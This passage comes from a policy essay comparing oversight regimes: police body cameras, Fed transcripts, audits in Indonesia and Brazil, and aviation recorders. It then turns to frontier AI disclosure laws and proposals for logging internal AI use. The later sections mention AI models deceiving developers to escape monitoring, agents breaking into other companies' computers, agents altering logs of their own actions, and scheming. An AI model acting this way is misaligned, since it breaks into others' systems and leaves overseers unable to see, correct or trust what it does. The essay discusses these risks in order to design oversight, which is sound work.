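| Outcome | With body camera footage | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Board could not determine what happened (2020 report) | 23% | 51% |
| Discourtesy allegations substantiated (2020 report) | 56% | 19% |
| Offensive language allegations substantiated (2020 report) | 37% | 15% |
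| Complaints in which the board reached a determination (2025) | 81% | 54% |

The second figure in the first row covers cases with no video of any kind. The gap is large for rudeness and slurs because body cameras record sound, which most surveillance cameras do not. In a determination, the board may find misconduct, or it may conclude that the officer followed the rules or that the incident never happened.

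According to its June 2026 report, the board substantiated allegations in 40% of investigations with video and 0% of those without. This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the 0% covers two cases at most. The board completed 127 full investigations that month and substantiated allegations in 51. For 51 to be 40% of the investigations with video, there must have been at least 125 of them.

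Even the larger comparisons can mislead, because complaints with and without video differ in other ways. Someone who cannot identify the officer often cannot get the footage either, so a complaint that lacks video may fail because the case was already weak. This makes footage look more useful than it is. But if officers leave their cameras off when they are about to break the rules, the cases without footage are the ones where it would have been most useful.

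The Chicago study largely avoids these problems because it compared districts instead of sorting complaints by whether they had video. Its 9.9-point rise in sustained complaints is a more credible estimate than the 37-point gap for discourtesy complaints in New York, though cameras may well help more with discourtesy complaints than with complaints in general.

### From a finding to a penalty

A finding of misconduct is usually only a recommendation. In New York, as in almost all American cities, the head of the police department has the final say on punishment. The NYPD's own investigators concluded that the Richards shooting was justified but that Richards "was contained and posed no immediate threat", and recommended disciplinary charges against two officers for how they handled the encounter. The commissioner at the time, James O'Neill, overruled them and instead docked the officers three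 vacation days for stopping for pizza before they answered the call.

This last decision, whether to impose discipline, can matter more than anything about the cameras. In 30% of cases in 2024, a record low, the commissioner imposed at least the discipline that the board had recommended. In 2025 the figure was 84%. The board's annual report attributes the change to the end of a policy under which the department dismissed cases that, it said, had arrived too close to the 18-month limit. The department dismissed 890 cases for this reason in 2024, including some that the board had closed more than 60 days before the limit. A new commissioner, Jessica Tisch, ended the policy in the second quarter of 2025.

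If that explanation is right, one administrative decision nearly tripled the chance that the department would act on a finding. Better recording could not have had that effect, since the board already had footage for nearly all its full investigations. But according to the annual report, these dismissals fell by only 8% in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with such a large jump, so the policy's exact contribution is uncertain.

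The board was partly to blame for the late cases. A separate audit by the NYC Comptroller (2025) found that the board had sent many findings to the police near the end of the 18 months, and that more than half of the cases without formal charges ended in no discipline as a result. In 2025 a full investigation took 432 days on average, which left less than four months for everything else.

Officers can also leave before the process ends. In March 2024 police shot and killed Win Rozario, a 19-year-old in a mental health crisis. One of the officers facing charges retired before a disciplinary trial could take place, according to *Mayor Mamdani Directs First Comprehensive Review of NYPD Use of Force* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The department now has a notification system intended to help it finish such cases before an officer retires. The mayor also announced that the department would give its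 final report on a killing to families who want it, and that the city would triple the police inspector general's staff. The measures did not include direct access for the complaint board.

### Reasons to withhold footage

Police departments have good reasons not to publish all their footage. Officers enter people's homes and film them when they are injured, undressed or grieving, and someone who calls for help has not agreed to appear online. Publishing a video before a trial may influence jurors, and witnesses who watch it may describe the video instead of what they remember. Eleven of the departments in ProPublica's count said they could not release footage during an investigation. Officers also have a right to a fair hearing, and a short clip can make lawful force look worse than it was.

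These are mostly arguments for blurring faces, delaying release or asking for consent. They do not justify leaving the decision entirely to the police, who may cite privacy when it suits them. The NYPD told a court that it had blurred the Richards footage partly to protect his family, but his parents said in sworn statements that the department had never asked them and that they wanted all of it released. In Montgomery, Alabama, where a police dog killed a burglary suspect in 2018, the authorities argued against release partly because the officers could face "embarrassment".

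Privacy is a weaker objection to showing footage to an oversight agency than to releasing it publicly, because the agency's staff can watch it without publishing it. The NYPD's main argument against such access concerns sealed records, such as those of arrests that did not lead to a conviction. In 2023 a police official said that giving the complaint board direct access while still obeying confidentiality law was an "insurmountable obstacle."

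Seventeen organisations disagreed in Reinvent Albany's *Int. 1451-2025, Granting CCRB Direct Access to NYPD Body-Worn Camera (BWC) Footage* (2026), a letter urging the Council to override the veto. They pointed out that the bill required the board to comply with the sealing laws, and said that the only barrier was the department's unwillingness. That goes too far, because Darche, who supported the bill, told the Council that the board would need an exemption from the sealing laws to get its full benefit. The police union worried instead that people who "don't value or understand your work" would be able to second-guess officers in real time, as Police1 reports. That is an objection to civilian oversight itself, and faster access makes it more pressing.

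### Letting software watch

No department can afford to have people watch all of its footage, but software could review it all. Voigt and Eberhardt (2026) propose this as a police reform in *Use AI to Analyze Bodyworn Camera Footage*. Human Rights Watch's search of 4,400 hours of video from the Rio raid showed that outside investigators can use software this way too.

The potential gain is large even if the software makes many mistakes. Suppose that 500 of a department's 100,000 videos show misconduct, and that software flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 2,390 videos, of which 400, or about one in six, would show misconduct. That is about 33 times the 12 cases reviewers would expect to find by watching 2,390 videos chosen at random.

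Real software would easily detect insults and shouting in the audio, but it would have more trouble judging whether an officer had legal grounds to stop someone, which may depend on what happened before the recording began. Software also tends to find only what its users thought to look for, which is why the investigators in Rio had to train a second model.

The police could also control the software much as they control the footage. A department could set the threshold so high that the software flags very little, or keep the results from the complaint board. It might prefer not to run the software, since a warning that supervisors ignored would be damaging evidence in a lawsuit. And if the flags go to supervisors like those who approved every stop in the New York sample, finding more misconduct will not lead to more discipline. A department could test this by sending the flags from randomly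 chosen precincts to outside reviewers and the rest to its own supervisors, then comparing how often each group found misconduct and how often a penalty followed.

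## Evidence from recorded meetings, audited officials and flight recorders

Police cameras film short encounters, but a company may spend weeks in meetings and memos deciding whether to release a product. Better evidence about how people behave in that kind of work comes from a central bank committee that learned its discussions would become public, and from local officials who knew that auditors would check their accounts. Aviation is a third comparison, because airlines record their crews mainly to learn from mistakes.

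### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. It has 19 members, 12 of whom can vote at any one time, and it meets eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the tapes were the only full record and that staff later erased them. Staff did record over the tapes, but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

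The committee's chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that members would stop raising half-formed ideas if they expected publication, leaving only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used the discovery to test whether this happened. Because staff had been recording the meetings all along, the study tested the effect of expected disclosure, not of recording.

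After 1993, members on average used about 45% more numbers in the policy part of the meeting and asked 29% fewer questions. But the economy had also changed, and the Fed had begun lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers should care more about how they come across in a published transcript. The main analysis covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 members in office at the time of the discovery.

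They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each speech concerns each group. They also analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members present views they have prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed an interest rate first and the others responded, so pressure to agree should be stronger there.

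This table shows how newcomers changed compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed:

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements made | No significant change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No significant change | 52% fewer |
| Overlap with the committee's topics | 7% less | 5.5% more |

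Newcomers apparently prepared more thoroughly and raised subjects that others had not. When the discussion turned to policy, they interrupted less and stayed closer to everyone else's topics. Their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan's proposal also rose by 3.5%.

Both findings are less secure than the table suggests. When Hansen and colleagues ran their analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose about as much as after the real change, although the rise at the false date was not statistically significant. The evidence for conformity relies partly on inferring agreement from the topics a member discussed. When the researchers instead used a human reader's record of disagreements, the result was in the same direction but no longer significant. Only one of their three measures of topic overlap rose significantly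 in the policy discussion.

To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence roughly the way search engines rank web pages. A member counts as influential if colleagues, particularly influential ones, later talk about the same topics. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on the measure. They conclude that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. However, a newcomer who had become good at guessing what Greenspan would discuss next would also look influential. The measure also doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

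This committee resembles a company's leadership more than a police patrol does, because its members are experts who read staff briefings and make difficult judgements under a powerful chair. But they risked only their reputations, and only after five years. Someone could use a company's minutes to sue it much sooner, so its managers have more reason to be guarded.

Managers can also settle a decision before the recorded meeting. In the week before each meeting, Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually to tell them which way he was leaning. This probably doesn't explain the results, which became stronger when the researchers left those governors out. The committee voluntarily followed closely an open-government law that prohibits the whole committee from meeting informally beforehand. Company executives usually face no such restriction on private conversations.

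### When watching decisions does harm

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) had already shown in theory why people might conform when others can see their decisions. Observing only the results of people's choices encourages them to use their best judgement, but observing the choices as well can encourage them to pick whatever a talented person would be expected to pick.

Suppose an adviser has to choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Half of all advisers are able and half are weak, but none of them knows which they are. Able advisers always recognise when A is right, but do no better than a coin toss when B is right. Weak advisers do no better than a coin toss in either case.

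If the boss sees only whether the choice succeeded, the adviser does best by following their own judgement. Success raises the boss's estimate that the adviser is able from 50% to 60%, and failure lowers it. On average, an adviser's judgement is right 3/4 of the time when A is the right choice and 1/2 of the time when B is, so the adviser succeeds 5/8 of the time.

Now suppose that the boss also sees which option the adviser chose. If advisers followed their judgement, the boss would estimate the chance that an adviser is able as follows:

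| Adviser's choice | If A was right | If B was right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing A never looks worse than choosing B, and it looks much better if A turns out to be right. So even an adviser who believes B is right will choose A. Once all advisers choose A, they are right only half the time, and the boss can no longer tell able advisers from weak ones.

This result holds only if advisers can show their ability much more easily with one option than with the other. If able advisers could recognise B at least three-quarters of the time, they could follow their judgement even while the boss watched, and the boss would benefit from the extra information. Advisers are also less likely to conform when they fear being visibly wrong. Prat concludes that a boss who can see results clearly can safely watch choices too, and that choices should generally stay private until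 their consequences are known. The Fed's five-year delay fits this advice.

The real-world evidence offered for the theory is only suggestive. American pension funds appeared to earn lower returns than mutual funds, although professional investors monitored the pension funds more closely and discussed strategy with their managers. The theory would predict this, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

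The theory is hard to apply to a company's safety decisions because outsiders who see only the results may learn very little about the company's judgement. Releasing a product with a 1% chance of causing a disaster will look fine 99 times out of 100. If outsiders watch the decisions instead, managers may choose what looks responsible over what they privately think is safest. Delaying disclosure helps only if the delay is long enough for the consequences to appear.

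The argument is much weaker for outright misconduct, because it concerns people who may suppress useful private judgement to look clever. Watching for officers who beat suspects or employees who falsify test results does not discourage any useful judgement.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A typical village received about $8,800. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that auditors would definitely examine their project.

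Olken measured theft as the gap between what a village said it had spent on a road and what the road should have cost. He estimated that cost without relying on the villages' accounts or the auditors' findings. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft.

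About 27.7% of spending on the main road materials and labour was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other small works, the difference was 9.1 points and significant. Overall, he estimates that the promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%.

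The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce missing spending, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public village meeting, where officials could face embarrassment or have to return money. Prosecution was possible but rare. Village heads could also lose the next election, and audits reduced missing spending most where the head faced re-election within two years.

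Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or improper tendering, and rarely proved theft. The audits ensured that someone with the power to punish misconduct would look for it, but that person often couldn't prove enough to act.

Officials may also have switched to benefits that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, where the average across all households was 30%. Olken thinks this was more likely to be favouritism than a way to get reliable workers.

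Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor officials. Villages normally held public meetings at which officials explained their spending, but people rarely came without a written invitation, and the village head could invite mostly supporters. His team distributed 300 or 500 invitations per meeting and, in some villages, added anonymous comment forms. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

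Villagers did better at protecting their own pay. Invitations cut missing labour spending by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up a much larger part of the budget. A worker who exposed wage theft might get money back, whereas everyone who used the road shared the benefit of exposing missing gravel. Comment forms also reduced missing spending when schools handed them out, which kept village officials from directing the forms to their supporters.

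The average effect of invitations is too uncertain to prove that community monitoring works less well than audits, because the data are consistent with a reduction of about nine points. But the pattern suggests that outsiders monitor best when they have a personal stake and officials do not control who takes part.

Like the village officials, company managers report on their own work and keep the records that could expose them. The main difference is that auditors can measure a finished road. They can also repeat a safety test that a company reports, but they have no comparable way to check whether managers honestly believed a product was safe.

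### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil began using a public lottery to choose municipalities for federal audits. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks checking accounts and inspecting public works. Their agency publishes the findings online and sends them to prosecutors, courts and the police, so officials risk both legal and political consequences.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities selected in the same audit lottery, some of which had, by chance, been audited before. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities than in those undergoing their first audit.

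This is much smaller than the 30% fall in Indonesia, but the two figures measure different effects. Olken measured the effect of knowing that an audit was certain to happen soon. In Brazil, municipalities that had been audited were about as likely to be audited in the future as those that had not, so Avis and colleagues measured how much having been audited changed later conduct. They also describe a Brazilian experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which officials learned that their chance of an audit in the coming year had risen by about 20 percentage points. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%, which suggests that the prospect of an audit can have a substantial effect even when the audit is not certain.

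News of the audits affected other mayors too. For each additional audited neighbouring municipality, corruption fell by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station and 10.4% in places with local television. Places without local media showed no effect. Publicity seems to have deterred mayors by making the risk of an audit more vivid.

Using a mathematical model of mayors' incentives, Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal penalties explains 72% of the fall in corruption. Municipalities that had been audited were about 20% more likely to face a police crackdown or have their mayor convicted of misconduct, and a conviction barred the mayor from public office for at least five years. The 72% figure depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody randomly varied the penalties.

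Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior municipal bureaucrats kept their jobs after audits, even when the evidence of corruption was strong. A company could have the same problem if a regulator fined it but left the responsible managers in place.

Previous audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork or poor storage of medicine. The estimate was a 2.3% fall, but it was so imprecise that the true fall could have been as large as the one in corruption. The Brazilian results are therefore better evidence for auditing dishonest reports than for auditing bad decisions, and companies' safety failures may often come from poor judgement or haste rather than theft.

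### Recording to learn

Large airliners carry two kinds of crash-resistant recorder. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound. Both run automatically, so pilots do not decide which moments to record. After a crash, independent investigators use the recordings to work out what happened and recommend changes.

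Even when recording is automatic, somebody has to preserve the record. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 during a flight from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, but nobody stopped the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio from the emergency.

Airlines also check data from ordinary flights for problems such as hard landings or overly fast approaches. A cluster of bad landings at one airport may point to a confusing procedure rather than one pilot's mistake. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use data from approved programmes to penalise airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Programmes commonly remove pilots' names from the data and let only a few trusted people, often including a union representative, identify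 and contact a crew.

These limits exist because pilots might otherwise oppose the programmes or fly to satisfy the monitoring software. An airline wants to learn from harmless mistakes before similar ones cause a crash, and punishing every mistake would make crews less willing to explain them. In Rocinha, Rio police officers with cameras did less policing, which shows how recording can backfire when people see it mainly as a source of evidence against them.

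It is hard to say how much these programmes have improved safety. Flying has become much safer over several decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The evidence that the programmes work is therefore weaker than the evidence for audits, though the reasoning behind the programmes is persuasive.

Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because their own lives are at risk. Police officers and company executives can often benefit from conduct that puts other people at risk, so a promise not to punish them could protect misconduct. The exception for deliberate acts addresses this in principle, but an organisation that decides which of its own acts were deliberate has an incentive to call misconduct an honest mistake.

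A flight data recorder is most like an automatic log of what an AI model did. It reveals much less about why people chose a course of action, which a company's decision log would have to capture. The cockpit voice recorder comes closer, but pilots talk in order to fly the plane and cannot easily move the conversation elsewhere. Executives can, so a boardroom microphone would be much easier to avoid than a cockpit one.

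## What frontier AI developers must record and disclose, and what has been proposed

Suppose an AI agent at a company rewrites part of the software that trains the company's next model, and the change turns out to be dangerous. Investigators would want both an activity log and a decision log. An activity log automatically records what an AI model was asked and what it did, so it would show the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and the files it changed. A decision log records what people at the company decided, on what evidence, and who approved it. It would show who let the agent change training software without review, and which test results they had seen first.

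A company can easily have activity logs without a decision log, or the reverse. Software can produce activity logs without anyone choosing what to include, but a decision log depends on people writing down their reasons. Current law mostly requires neither, and instead requires companies to write policies, reports and summaries. The people who receive these documents often have no right to see the underlying logs.

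### The law in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union all have disclosure rules for frontier AI developers:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | Part of the report on each model placed on the market |
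| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Whistleblower protection | Mainly for safety staff | None in the act | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
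| Activity log of internal use | Not required | Not required | No general requirement |
| Decision log | Only if the company's own framework promises one | Only if the company's own framework promises one | Code asks companies to keep track of key decisions |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must justify what they remove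 and keep the original text for five years, which is the only record-keeping period the law sets.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to someone outside the company, so internal use needs separate rules. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

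The state therefore receives a summary of an assessment that the company designed, carried out and wrote up itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's act provides for independent verification. The framework must also explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively".

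That review is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a decision log, because companies must follow their own frameworks. A missing approval is a violation if the framework requires written approval from a named executive, but if it only requires senior staff to consider the test results, almost any meeting would satisfy it.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In 2026, some AI agents broke into other companies' computers. If nobody is hurt in such a break-in and the damage is well below $1 billion, the developer has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer in this way. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

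Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangerous conduct that is legal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter, excluding any director whom a report accuses.

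The maximum penalty of one million dollars is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that could have to pay it, although a company could commit several violations.

With the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53 but is stricter about timing. The 72 hours for reporting an incident start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so a slow internal inquiry doesn't extend the deadline. A company also needs the regulator's agreement to replace the quarterly schedule with another.

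New York will also make large developers file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and charge them for the cost of the new office. The state will then know which companies to watch but not, as Kwon and Casper note, which systems they use internally. The office may be able to ask for more, because the act lets it decide what else the statement must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad.

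### Stronger powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers them a way to comply. Under the code, companies with the most capable models give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report when they put a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

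It is less clear how far these rules cover a model that never leaves the company. The Act applies to AI systems put into service for a company's "own use", and its main research exemption covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this language probably covers internal deployment, but key boundaries remain untested. Even if they are right, the main document for an internal model is the company's general safety framework, which is much less detailed than a report on the model itself. Companies also decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

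The code comes closer to requiring a decision log than either American law does. Companies that sign it agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and to show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Act explicitly requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but this rule would not ordinarily apply to coding agents inside an AI company.

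Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable powers. The Commission can also fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But it can obtain only records that exist, so a company that keeps poor logs has less to hand over.

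### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* predicted a long legal fight over the order and argued that the public would have to keep relying on whistleblowers in the meantime. New York went ahead with its final act three months after the order.

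Members of Congress have since put forward three serious bills. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They would give outsiders different amounts of access:

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. The July 2026 version relied on independent audits, incident reports and published model cards, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
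- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

Approval before release may come too late to affect internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An evaluator already working inside the company could have examined the model during those weeks. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the most promising of the three for access to activity logs, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

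Its liability rule could give companies more reason to investigate warnings, because they may have to pay for their models' actions, but it could also give managers more reason to keep those warnings out of decision logs. A duty to record safety decisions would make it harder to leave them out.

Companies may face outside auditors before any of these bills could become law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who can search a company's logs can check whether its summaries are true, but if the company selects which documents the auditor sees, the auditor can do little more than check those documents for consistency.

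### Publishing policies and capabilities

American disclosure law followed the failure of a more ambitious bill. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have set up a wider system of regulation for frontier models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about that bill. The following month they agreed on four narrower measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

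- tell the public when a company first observes a major new capability, without revealing how it got there;
- publish the goals and principles that a company trains its models to follow;
- publish "safety cases", the company's arguments that its models will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary;
- protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 adopted the last measure and a weaker version of the third, requiring companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It did not adopt the first, so a company doesn't have to publish its report until it releases a model, which may be long after it discovers what the model can do. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to close this gap because they worried that companies could build world-changing systems almost entirely in secret. They suggested that a government institute could announce such discoveries without naming the company, which would protect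 some commercial secrets, though competitors might guess the company's identity because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

None of the four measures would open either kind of log. A good safety case would come closest. It would contain much of the evidence and reasoning that belongs in a decision log, but not who accepted the safety case or what objections they overruled.

SB 53 looks more like Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published nearly three months before the bill became law. Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and release a "system card" summarising each new model's tests and safeguards. It also proposed making it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework. Existing whistleblower laws, which protect employees who report lawbreaking, would then cover those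 who report such lies.

Anthropic argued against detailed government standards because methods for testing AI go out of date within months. This is a real problem for any law that names particular tests, but a much weaker objection to a record-keeping rule, since a company can log whichever test it used, the results and who approved the release. Anthropic's proposal would also have applied to Anthropic, so it is useful evidence of how much disclosure one company could tolerate, but not of how much the public needs.

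A common worry is that this kind of disclosure substitutes for binding limits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. A company that publishes a framework with weak limits and follows it can still comply with the law. Because the state can fine companies for breaking their own promises, companies also have a reason to promise less.

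Anthropic argues that transparency is an interim step that gives policymakers the evidence to decide whether they need stronger rules. Events since then partly support this, because disclosure law has not ended the demand for limits. Little more than a year after SB 53 became law, members of Congress were proposing to let the government block models. But none of those bills has passed, and the argument works only if companies disclose the evidence that would justify stronger rules. Policymakers who see only polished summaries may conclude that they need no further rules.

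### Logging what AI does inside the company

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues directly for activity logs in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. Companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code, Adler argues, including code meant to contain the models themselves. Adler thinks an AI company is more like a laboratory that works with dangerous germs than a carmaker, because a failure inside could spread to the rest of the world. A carmaker can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering anyone outside.

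At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of deception, and follow up on anything worrying. These steps correspond to the three terms in the deterrence formula for police cameras: recording misconduct, seeing it and acting on it. Analysing logs afterwards cannot stop an agent that does its damage in minutes, so Adler expects companies will soon also need systems that intervene in real time.

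Adler concluded from public materials that companies did not monitor most internal use, and advised readers to assume this of any company that had not said otherwise. That assumption is cautious, but a company's silence is weak evidence of what it does. OpenAI has since described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Adler's proposal also concerns how a company monitors its own models, so a company could adopt all of it and still disclose nothing to outsiders.

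Monitoring everything costs money. Text takes up far less space than video, so analysing the logs probably costs more than storing them, especially if people have to investigate many false alarms. *The commercial case for monitoring every trajectory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the records are also useful to the companies themselves, which can, for instance, search past activity when somebody discovers a new security flaw. (A trajectory is the full sequence of steps an AI agent takes on a task.) This makes it more plausible that companies will keep logs voluntarily, but logs built for business purposes may leave out what a safety investigator needs.

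The same post describes hypothetical software that compares how executives spend their time with the strategy they have announced. That might produce a surprisingly good decision log, because people increasingly think through decisions with AI. But employees might object, because a complete log of internal AI use would include their half-formed ideas and complaints about colleagues. An employee who asks a model to help draft a whistleblower report would leave a copy with the company it accuses.

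Logs could also duplicate customers' data, since Kwon and Casper describe how companies could use internal models to analyse their users' behaviour in detail. A company could reduce the privacy risks to staff and customers by having software scan the logs first, letting a small team read only what the software flags, and barring managers from their own staff's records. However, the team would miss any problem the software did not flag.

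Logs can also create security risks. A full record of a company's code and experiments would be valuable to a thief, and an agent with broad access to the company's computers might alter the record of its own actions. The usual defence is to store logs on a separate system where agents can add entries but cannot change or delete them. If a rule required logging but not this kind of protection, a company could comply with it and still have logs that were easy to alter.

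### Telling outsiders about internal use

In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), companies gave different answers about whether outside safety testing had come before or after they deployed a model broadly within the company. SB 53 does not require any company to wait for outside tests.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wanted oversight to start before a company puts a model to work. They wrote for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their five recommendations were to:

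- test for scheming before internal use, and control models that show it;
- set rules on which employees can use a model and for what;
- create an internal board to supervise deployment decisions, and a team to monitor the models;
- give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a system card before internal deployment;
- prepare emergency plans with the government.

Under this proposal, the team would need activity logs to monitor the models, and the board's approvals could form a decision log if the board had to write down its reasons. But both bodies would belong to the company, and Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies rather than legislators. They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for information. That might attract companies that want the help, but it would give governments little leverage over companies that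 don't.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what companies should report. They cover any model that a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. Without this, a company could avoid reporting on a model's internal use simply by releasing it. They sort the disclosures into four categories, and raise objections to each:

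| Category | Examples of disclosures | Objection | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones | Reveals strategy and could encourage rivals to race | Tell regulators first and the public later |
| Usage | How long models run without human steering; what share of changes to training systems an expert reviews | Reveals how the company works and may attract criticism | Publish a general summary and share details in confidence |
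| Safety mitigations | What monitoring exists and how the company has tested it | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade it | Redact specifics and show them to trusted reviewers |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff report incidents | Exposes weak practices | Keep outside reviews confidential |

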